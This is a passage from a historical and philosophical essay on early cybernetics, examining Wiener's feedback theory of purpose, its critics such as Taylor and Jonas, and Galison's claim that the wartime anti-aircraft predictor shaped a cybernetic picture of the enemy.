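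Nahas suggests that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses "feedback" in two ways. On this reading, all purposeful behavior needs a signal from the goal at some point, if only to start it, while teleological behavior needs signals throughout. The snake fits this reading because it sees the frog before it strikes. But a signal that only starts a movement is not negative feedback as the paper defines it, because it does not measure a remaining error. The reading also doesn't cover another of the paper's examples, a machine that someone has set to hit a luminous object although the machine cannot detect light, because no signal from the light reaches the machine. The person who set it saw the light, and the purpose seems to be that person's.

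The phrase "may be interpreted" is a more serious problem, because a determined observer can interpret almost anything as directed to a goal. The three men conceded that their definition was vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but defended the concept by appealing to voluntary action. They argued that someone who decides to drink chooses the goal of bringing the glass to the mouth, and the muscles follow automatically. They therefore called the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact". They added that physiologists who stimulated the brain's motor areas had failed to reproduce voluntary movement because they triggered an output without triggering a purpose.

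This defense is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. It bases purpose on a person's awareness of acting voluntarily, which an observer restricted to inputs and outputs cannot see. It also doesn't explain how a torpedo, which has no voluntary acts, can have a purpose. If purpose is a fact about human physiology, the authors still had to explain what the corresponding fact about a machine would be.

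### The exchange with Richard Taylor

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked the definition in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), after *Cybernetics* had made the paper's views famous. He began with its basic terms. If behavior is any change in relation to the surroundings, he noted, a still object behaves whenever things move around it. He also complained that the paper never defined "correlation", although its definition of a goal depends on the word.

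His counterexamples, which Nahas describes, rely on that gap. If a clock breaks down at midnight on 1 January, it reaches a final condition with a definite correlation in time to another event, the start of the year, so its breakdown counts as purposeful. A roulette wheel weighted on one side also counts as purposeful, because it comes to rest in a definite position. These cases show that the definition of purposeful behavior is too broad. The clock does not refute the narrower definition of teleological behavior, since a clock that breaks down is not correcting any error.

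Taylor also argued that the definition is too narrow, because it makes the goal an object or event with which the searcher can be correlated. King Arthur's knights searched for the Holy Grail, and their search had a purpose even if there was no Grail to send them signals or stand in any relation to them. A growing organism raises a similar problem, since the adult form it is developing towards does not exist yet. Even the torpedo fits the definition less neatly than it seems to, because its goal is presumably the ship's destruction, not the ship itself.

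Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, protesting that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything they had written. But they made a concession on the weighted wheel. According to Nahas, they revised the classification to include passive purposeful behavior, with the weighted roulette and the compass needle as examples. This makes the scheme more consistent, but a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl would seem to qualify too, and few people would say it has a purpose in any sense that matters to biology or psychology.

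They still insisted that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act" and not from the structure of the thing that acts. In a passage that Cziko quotes, they imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a human being or a mechanism was driving.

The car example shows that identical behavior gives an observer identical evidence, but the purposes behind it may still differ. Suppose that a second driver is chasing the man to return his wallet and brakes too late. For most of the chase, the two cars follow the same path. Rosenblueth and Wiener could fairly answer that an observer could tell the drivers apart with more observation, for instance by moving the man behind a wall and watching what each driver does next. But the observer would then be using behavior as evidence of what each driver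 wants, which treats the want as something other than the behavior itself.

Taylor took roughly that position in his rejoinder. He granted that the reply had clarified their view and that he should have stated his own, but he denied that the omission weakened his criticisms. He held that a thing behaves purposefully when it desires an outcome and acts in a way it believes will bring that outcome about. The belief need not be conscious. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold, even if he never thought about the chair.

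Taylor's account covers the search for the Grail, because a knight can want and believe in something that does not exist. It excludes the torpedo, and probably the amoeba as well. But it relies on desires and beliefs without explaining them, while feedback at least explains how a physical thing can steer towards an outcome.

Taylor also pointed out that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a nearly identical thesis in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Nahas traces the idea to Perry's Harvard colleague Edwin Holt, who in 1915 imagined a swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on one side that drives a fin on the other. With one such pair it only turns in a circle, but a second pair lets it swim towards the light. Holt thought this amounted to real behavior, directed at an object.

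Perry had already encountered the problem of the missing goal. He observed that someone hunting for a pin is not responding to any particular pin, and can keep hunting when there is none to find. Wiener took courses from both men as a graduate student, but Nahas describes the evidence that they influenced cybernetics as limited and circumstantial.

### Where the goal is, and whose it is

Moving the goal inside the organism is one way to save the feedback account. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, agrees with Wiener that negative feedback is the key to purpose. A feedback system needs a comparator, which subtracts what the system senses from a reference value to produce the error. Yin argues that Wiener wrongly placed the comparator in the environment, so that the organism merely receives an error and reacts to it. This criticism fits the 1943 paper fairly well, since the paper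 refers repeatedly to signals "from the goal".

Yin illustrates the difference with a fly inside a rotating striped drum, which turns in the same direction as the drum. In a textbook that Yin criticizes, the slip between the drum's speed and the fly's is an error that reaches the fly from outside, so the fly can never quite keep up, because without any slip nothing would make it turn. Yin argues that the slip is just what the fly sees. The fly's brain compares it with an internal reference value, perhaps zero, and turns the body to reduce the difference.

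An internal reference value largely answers Taylor's objection about the Grail. Yin's example is a thermostat set to 25 degrees in a room at 10. The setting exists before the room is warm, and the 15-degree difference drives the furnace. If the furnace is too weak to heat the room past 20 degrees, it will keep running toward a temperature the room never reaches. A knight's search is far more complicated, but it need not depend on a signal from the Grail either.

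This repair gives up part of the 1943 program, because the reference value belongs to the internal organization that a behavioristic study ignores. An observer can still work out what a system is controlling from outside, by disturbing things and noting which ones the system holds steady. Yin describes a person holding an umbrella in the wind, whose arm pushes back against each gust to keep the umbrella upright. But a compass needle also returns to north after a push, even though it contains no comparator. The original requirement of active behavior would have excluded the needle, since it supplies no energy of its own, but Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped that requirement in 1950.

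A thermostat's user chooses the setting, which raises the question of whether the purpose belongs to the device or the user. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose criticisms of cybernetics Nahas discusses, thought that Wiener and his colleagues had confused serving a purpose with having one. He gave the example of a pilot steering a ship with the help of instruments, where everyone would say that the purpose belongs to the pilot. If a servomechanism takes over, then on the cybernetic account the purpose must belong to the whole assembly of sensors, steering gear and connections. Jonas replied that holding a course is only a means to some further end. He argued that a pilot who merely follows orders is acting like a robot, and that the purpose then lies with whoever gave the orders, so it must eventually be traced to someone who has ends of their own.

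Jonas believed that it stops at living things. A stone continues to exist without doing anything, but an organism must keep taking in matter and energy or die, so its survival depends on what it does. Yin reaches a similar view from engineering. He argues that an organism's reference values belong to it alone and ultimately serve variables such as body temperature and blood sugar, which it must control to live. But Yin thinks a hierarchy of feedback systems can account for purpose, while Jonas denied that feedback could account for the ends it serves.

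Survival cannot be the whole answer, since a salmon swims upriver to spawn and then dies. Nahas proposes that an agent, a thing with purposes of its own, pursues a way of life. A way of life consists of many goal-directed activities that fit together over a whole life cycle. Spawning is part of the salmon's way of life even though the salmon dies afterward. On this view, an observer cannot tell whether a thing has its own purposes by watching it close in on a target once. A torpedo and a cat may both head for where their target will be, but the cat also eats what it catches, sleeps, avoids dogs and raises kittens.

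## Did cybernetics inherit a wartime picture of the enemy?

Many of the examples in the 1943 paper are weapons or hunters, but the historian Peter Galison thinks the war influenced cybernetics more deeply. In *The Ontology of the Enemy: Norbert Wiener and the Cybernetic Vision* (1994; long passages on Hypothesis, 2022), he argues that Wiener started from a picture of an enemy pilot and extended it to the Allied gunner, the human mind and finally nature. If he is right, people who adopt the cybernetic view of a person also adopt part of that picture of the enemy.

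### From the pilot to nature

The Allies pictured their enemies in more than one way. American, British and Australian soldiers often thought of the Japanese as lice, ants or vermin. For bomber crews, height made the people below anonymous. A British censor who read airmen's letters in 1942 found that almost all of them expressed satisfaction at German suffering, but found no "vindictiveness or fanaticism". Wiener had a third picture of the enemy, whom he did not think racially inferior. Galison (1994) describes this enemy as a rational, calculating opponent whom speed, distance and metal hid from the people trying to shoot him down.

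Nobody on the ground could question this pilot, so Wiener treated him and his aircraft together as a "black box", something known only by its inputs and outputs. Najafi and Galison explain that the term came from wartime radar work, where an engineer could use a circuit without knowing its layout. If an aircraft rocks from side to side every two seconds, the cause might be a design fault, a clumsy pilot or regular gusts of wind, but one can predict the next rock without knowing which.

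Wiener and Bigelow imagined a servomechanism inside the box. An aircraft responds late to its controls, and a pilot trying to hold a straight line corrects harder the further he strays from it. They added that his bodily sensations often contradict what he sees, so he must ignore them to fly precisely. Galison thinks they gave their laboratory operator a lagging control to produce the same conflict.

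The gunner also has delays, first between deciding to turn the gun and moving the controls, and then before the gun responds. Wiener wanted to describe the whole contest between pilot and gunner in the same terms. He later recalled that he and Bigelow understood the machinery of gun pointing far better than the psychology, so they looked for "a mechanical analogue of the gun pointer and the airplane pilot". In Galison's account, this is where the picture of the enemy came to describe the Allies too.

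Wiener then extended the model to the mind. On the day of the July 1942 demonstration, Stibitz recorded him saying that the predictor was one of the closest mechanical approaches yet to physiological behavior. In November 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring sent Wiener a list of mental functions, initially 14, and challenged him to design a circuit that matched the inputs and outputs of each. Boring had already put some of them into suitable terms, describing introspection, for instance, as a reaction to a reaction. In their 1950 reply to Taylor, Wiener and Rosenblueth maintained that humans do not differ from machines as objects of scientific study.

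Wiener finally extended the picture of the enemy to nature. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he wrote that a scientist plays a game against disorganization, and he asked what kind of devil this opponent was. A Manichean devil wants to win and will bluff or change tactics to do it, as a chess player might. An Augustinian devil is only disorder, which can be hard to overcome but doesn't change the rules when someone begins to understand them. Wiener classed nature as Augustinian. He also thought of living things and machines as allies in this struggle, since both seem to resist locally the world's drift towards disorder. *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes the passage, which calls this drift "the general tendency for the increase of entropy".

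Galison concludes that the cultural meaning of cybernetic devices is "indissolubly tied to their genealogy". He points out that weapons started the cybernetic age, although thermostats and governors had existed long before. But he also says it would be a mistake to see cybernetics as a set of beliefs that logic forced on anyone. His claim is about what the ideas came to mean to the people who used them, which doesn't determine whether a feedback equation is sound.

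Galison sees the same movement from enemy to self elsewhere. After the atomic bombings, American experts who had walked through the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki began to ask what such a bomb would do to Pittsburgh. Planners then mapped American cities as targets and looked for ways to spread out their housing and factories. He accepts that many other forces drove the growth of suburbs.

### The pilot in the box

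In his 2003 interview with Najafi, Galison said that the predictor built up its statistics from one pilot's run and that in this sense it "was learning". Mindell also uses the word and compares the device to a very simple neural network. This description is generous, because the predictor received new positions in every run but its weights came from earlier runs. The memory-point method, which drew a straight line through two points, also used new positions from the aircraft it was following, and few people would call that learning. The error correction that Wiener added in January 1943 came closer to learning, but it brought no clear advantage.

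Galison's evidence that each pilot had his own style comes from the light-spot apparatus. Data from one operator predicted another operator badly, but each operator's errors were very consistent from run to run. These operators were people at a laboratory control. In the interview, Galison presented the result as a finding about pilots and forecasts of 20 seconds, though he added that the device never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead. He quotes a record of the July 1942 demonstration in the article, where the limit is given as two seconds and described as "a very serious limitation". If every pilot needed his own statistics, a gun crew would have had to collect them in the few seconds before it fired.

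A cunning enemy is even harder to find in the wartime record. The pilots in Wiener's 1942 report are mostly trying to fly straight, and Wiener soon set deliberate evasion aside. Galison (1994), by contrast, likens Wiener's enemy to the "perfectly intelligent, perfectly ruthless operators" of John von Neumann's theory of games, and describes a machine for anticipating an enemy's zigzags.

Wiener's method relied on steady statistics, so a pilot who found out how the predictor worked could have defeated it by changing his habits. In the terms Wiener used later, he had designed the predictor for an Augustinian opponent, one that does not change its tactics to win. In *Cybernetics* he also rejected von Neumann's ruthless player as a portrait of real people, calling it a distortion of the facts.

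Galison could fairly reply that he is writing about what cybernetics came to mean. The dodging pilot is more prominent in *Cybernetics* than in the 1942 report, and far more people read the book. The picture of a cunning enemy probably owes more to Wiener's postwar writing than to his wartime work. If so, later readers still inherited that picture, but they got it from an account of the predictor that was more dramatic than the predictor itself.

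### The man at the handwheel

According to Galison, seeing the pilot as a servomechanism led easily to seeing the gunner as one. Others had already come to see the gunner this way without first considering the pilot. Sperry, for instance, called the men who worked its directors "manual servo-mechanisms". In May 1941 Harold Hazen, the MIT engineer who later ran Division 7, visited the Army's anti-aircraft research facilities and wrote to Weaver that the section should learn all it could about the "dynamic characteristics of the human being as a servo". He wanted to know how people responded to signals of different frequencies, how much individuals varied, and what made the same person respond differently at different times. Mindell dates Wiener's first mention of the human operator as a feedback element to the spring of 1942, about a year later.

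By then the section was paying for a lot of research on operators. Engineers at the Foxboro Company varied the friction, inertia and gearing of hand and foot controls. At Iowa State College, John Atanasoff, better known for an early electronic computer, tested whether people tracked more precisely with small knobs, which use the fingers, than with handwheels, which use the arms and back. Other researchers tested the effects of loud noises, electric shocks and drugs. One study examined five British seamen, two of whom had broken down in combat off Crete. Psychologists tried to identify the two through psychiatric interviews, inkblot tests and eye examinations, but failed. Wiener saw some of this work on his 1942 tour, which included Foxboro and a Princeton laboratory in Virginia that studied how people worked with machines.

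E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories gave the most exact account in a memorandum of May 1942, which followed an error in aim around a complete loop. The operator's eye and brain detect the difference between the telescope's direction and the target's, his muscles amplify it, and the handwheel and gears turn the telescope to reduce it. "This is a negative feedback system," Ferrell wrote. He added that if some frequencies went around the loop with the wrong timing, the system could oscillate and the tracking would become jerky. Ferrell was explaining the behavior of an ordinary gun crew by the same fault that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described in the patient with the glass of water.

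Hazen and Ferrell were thinking about Allied crews turning handwheels, which didn't require a picture of the enemy. Wiener recalled the gun pointer and the pilot together, without putting the pilot first. Even the "pilot" in the light-spot experiment was tracking a target, which is much closer to a gun crew's job than to flying a bomber. Wiener and Bigelow are at least as likely to have based their picture of the enemy on the gunner as the reverse.

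George Philbrick, an engineer in Division 7, also extended ideas from gunnery to ordinary life. In 1945 he wrote that people "track" during every conscious moment, constantly correcting errors of alignment in the familiar operations of living. Mindell considers this vision parallel to Wiener's but distinct from it, and regards Wiener as an inspired spokesman for ideas already spreading among control engineers.

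Mindell's evidence therefore weakens the claim that the enemy pilot was the source of the cybernetic picture of human beings. But it strengthens the broader claim that the picture came out of the war, since almost everyone he describes was working under a military contract.

Readers of "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" in 1943 would have met a target-seeking torpedo, but they could hardly have inherited a picture of an enemy pilot, whom the paper does not mention. Mindell argues that in this paper Wiener recast military control "in a civilian mold". Secrecy kept Wiener from describing the predictor, and his new partners were physiologists, whose work lay outside the war effort. Mindell also finds that Wiener never cited the engineers Elmer Sperry, Bode or Hazen in his writing on cybernetics, and that he named Leibniz, Pascal, Maxwell and Gibbs as its ancestors.

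### Other beginnings

Physiologists had studied self-correction for years before the war. Walter Cannon, who worked with Rosenblueth at Harvard, described in *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932) how the body keeps its internal conditions steady. In the same decade, the Spanish neuroscientist Rafael Lorente de Nó, a student of Santiago Ramón y Cajal, described closed chains of nerve cells in which activity could circulate. Rosenblueth moved to Mexico City in 1944, and Wiener kept working with him there. Hui (2024), in *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, says the word "cybernetics" came out of Wiener's collaboration with Rosenblueth and his research group.

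In Britain, cybernetics developed around the study of the brain, as Pickering relates in a chapter of Hui's collection. In 1940, the year Wiener began work on the predictor, the psychiatrist Ross Ashby published a paper on adaptation as a form of equilibrium.

In a reply to reviewers of the book *Code*, the media theorist Bernard Dionysius Geoghegan argues that anthropologists were questioning the idea of a self-contained, self-governing individual before engineers and mathematicians took an interest. Among these anthropologists were Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, who filmed and photographed life in Bali in the 1930s. Geoghegan thinks Mead and Bateson played down their own part and gave the engineers too much credit. He believes there would have been no "cybernetics moment" without them and the foundation officers who organized the postwar Macy Conferences, where the field took shape.

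If Geoghegan is right, the blurring of person and machine that Galison traces to air defense also had a source in research in Bali. Geoghegan points out that this research relied on Dutch colonial administration and on local assistants whose work went largely unseen. A historian who ties cybernetics to its origins, as Galison does, could therefore tie it to colonial rule as well.

None of these other beginnings quite replaces the predictor. Cannon's work helps to explain why Rosenblueth was receptive to Wiener and Bigelow's question about patients, but the question came out of their work on guns. The anthropologists help to explain why cybernetics found an audience beyond engineering, but not why three men published a theory of purpose based on negative feedback in January 1943. Still, the rival histories show that people could reach many of the same ideas without an opponent in mind, which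 makes it harder to argue that the ideas themselves imply an enemy.

### Carrying the past along

Galison conceded much of this in the 2003 interview. He said that as a historian he would never claim that events had to happen as they did. He also agreed that Bateson had other aims and was "not trying to kill people with torpedoes" when he used feedback to describe how societies work.

He also gave a more practical reason for the war's influence. By the time it ended, thousands of engineers and scientists had worked with feedback and black boxes, many of them in a $2 billion radar program, so they understood at once what Wiener was talking about. This is easier to check than a claim about inherited meaning, and it does not depend on how anyone pictured a pilot. It would explain why cybernetics spread so fast after 1945 even if Mindell is right about the gunner.

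Galison rejected both the view that an idea's later users must answer for all of its past and the view that they need answer for none of it. He said that Nazi researchers had developed life jackets in concentration camps, and that wearing a life jacket does not endorse the camps. But he did not think anyone could fully separate cybernetics from its military setting. He had in mind writers such as the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, who used the cyborg, a fusion of organism and machine, to challenge fixed ideas about nature and gender. In the 1994 article he warned that using the cyborg this way risks reducing human abilities to "tactical moves and countermoves".

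The warning is reasonable as advice to look for such assumptions, but it does not show that they are present in any particular case. A biologist who models blood sugar as a feedback system has no opponent in the model, whereas a strategist who models a rival state may well have one. The history of the predictor is not enough to establish which uses carry the assumptions, so someone has to examine each use.

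The philosopher Mathieu Triclot, writing in Hui's collection, emphasizes that Wiener refused to apply the mathematics of cybernetics directly to society. Wiener thought that social scientists have only "short statistical runs" and partly create what they observe. He also thought that much of the study of society had to be left to historians and their narratives. The predictor had suffered from short runs too, and Wiener may have had that in mind. His restraint doesn't fit well with Galison's picture of a theory that expanded to cover the universe.

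### "A Scientist Rebels"

During the war Wiener had few doubts about weapons. He proposed filling the sky with burning gas to destroy aircraft, and setting fire to forests and grain crops. After the predictor failed, he wrote that he still wished he had produced "something to kill a few of the enemy". The atomic bomb changed his mind. In a letter that Galison (1994) quotes, he described "an acute attack of conscience" and said he had thought of giving up science because he knew no way to publish his work and keep it out of the wrong hands.

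When a researcher on guided missiles asked Wiener for a copy of his wartime report on prediction, Wiener refused, and in January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published his reasons under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote of "the tragic insolence of the military mind". A discussion of Wiener that Schultz (1999) posted to the nettime mailing list, which explicitly addresses Galison's argument, states that he refused military research from then on. Mindell, however, found that Wiener occasionally consulted for the military into the early 1950s. The discussion also describes a constant tension between Wiener's belief in human freedom and his use of cybernetics to make "more effective killing machines", but his predictor never went into service.

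Triclot gives the refusal more weight. He reads the way Wiener assembled the cybernetics group, mixing disciplines and welcoming philosophy, as a rejection of science's enlistment in the Cold War. This reading fits Wiener better than it fits the group, whose members, as Triclot himself notes, held competing political views. Near the end of the war, Wiener had planned a "Teleological Society" with von Neumann and the computer designer Howard Aiken, and he expected its meeting to be closed to the public because so much of the subject was tied to war work.

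Galison reads the change of heart as a sign of how closely Wiener associated cybernetics with weapons. He observes that Wiener looked for wider uses of his ideas during the war because the predictor was too weak, then tried to keep them away from the military afterwards because he thought they were too powerful. But the missile researcher had asked for a method of prediction, and that method does not include a model of an enemy. Wiener had written the report with economic data in mind as well as gunnery. The report was already in circulation, so he could not withdraw it, and engineers built much of the postwar theory of estimation and control on it, often for military use.
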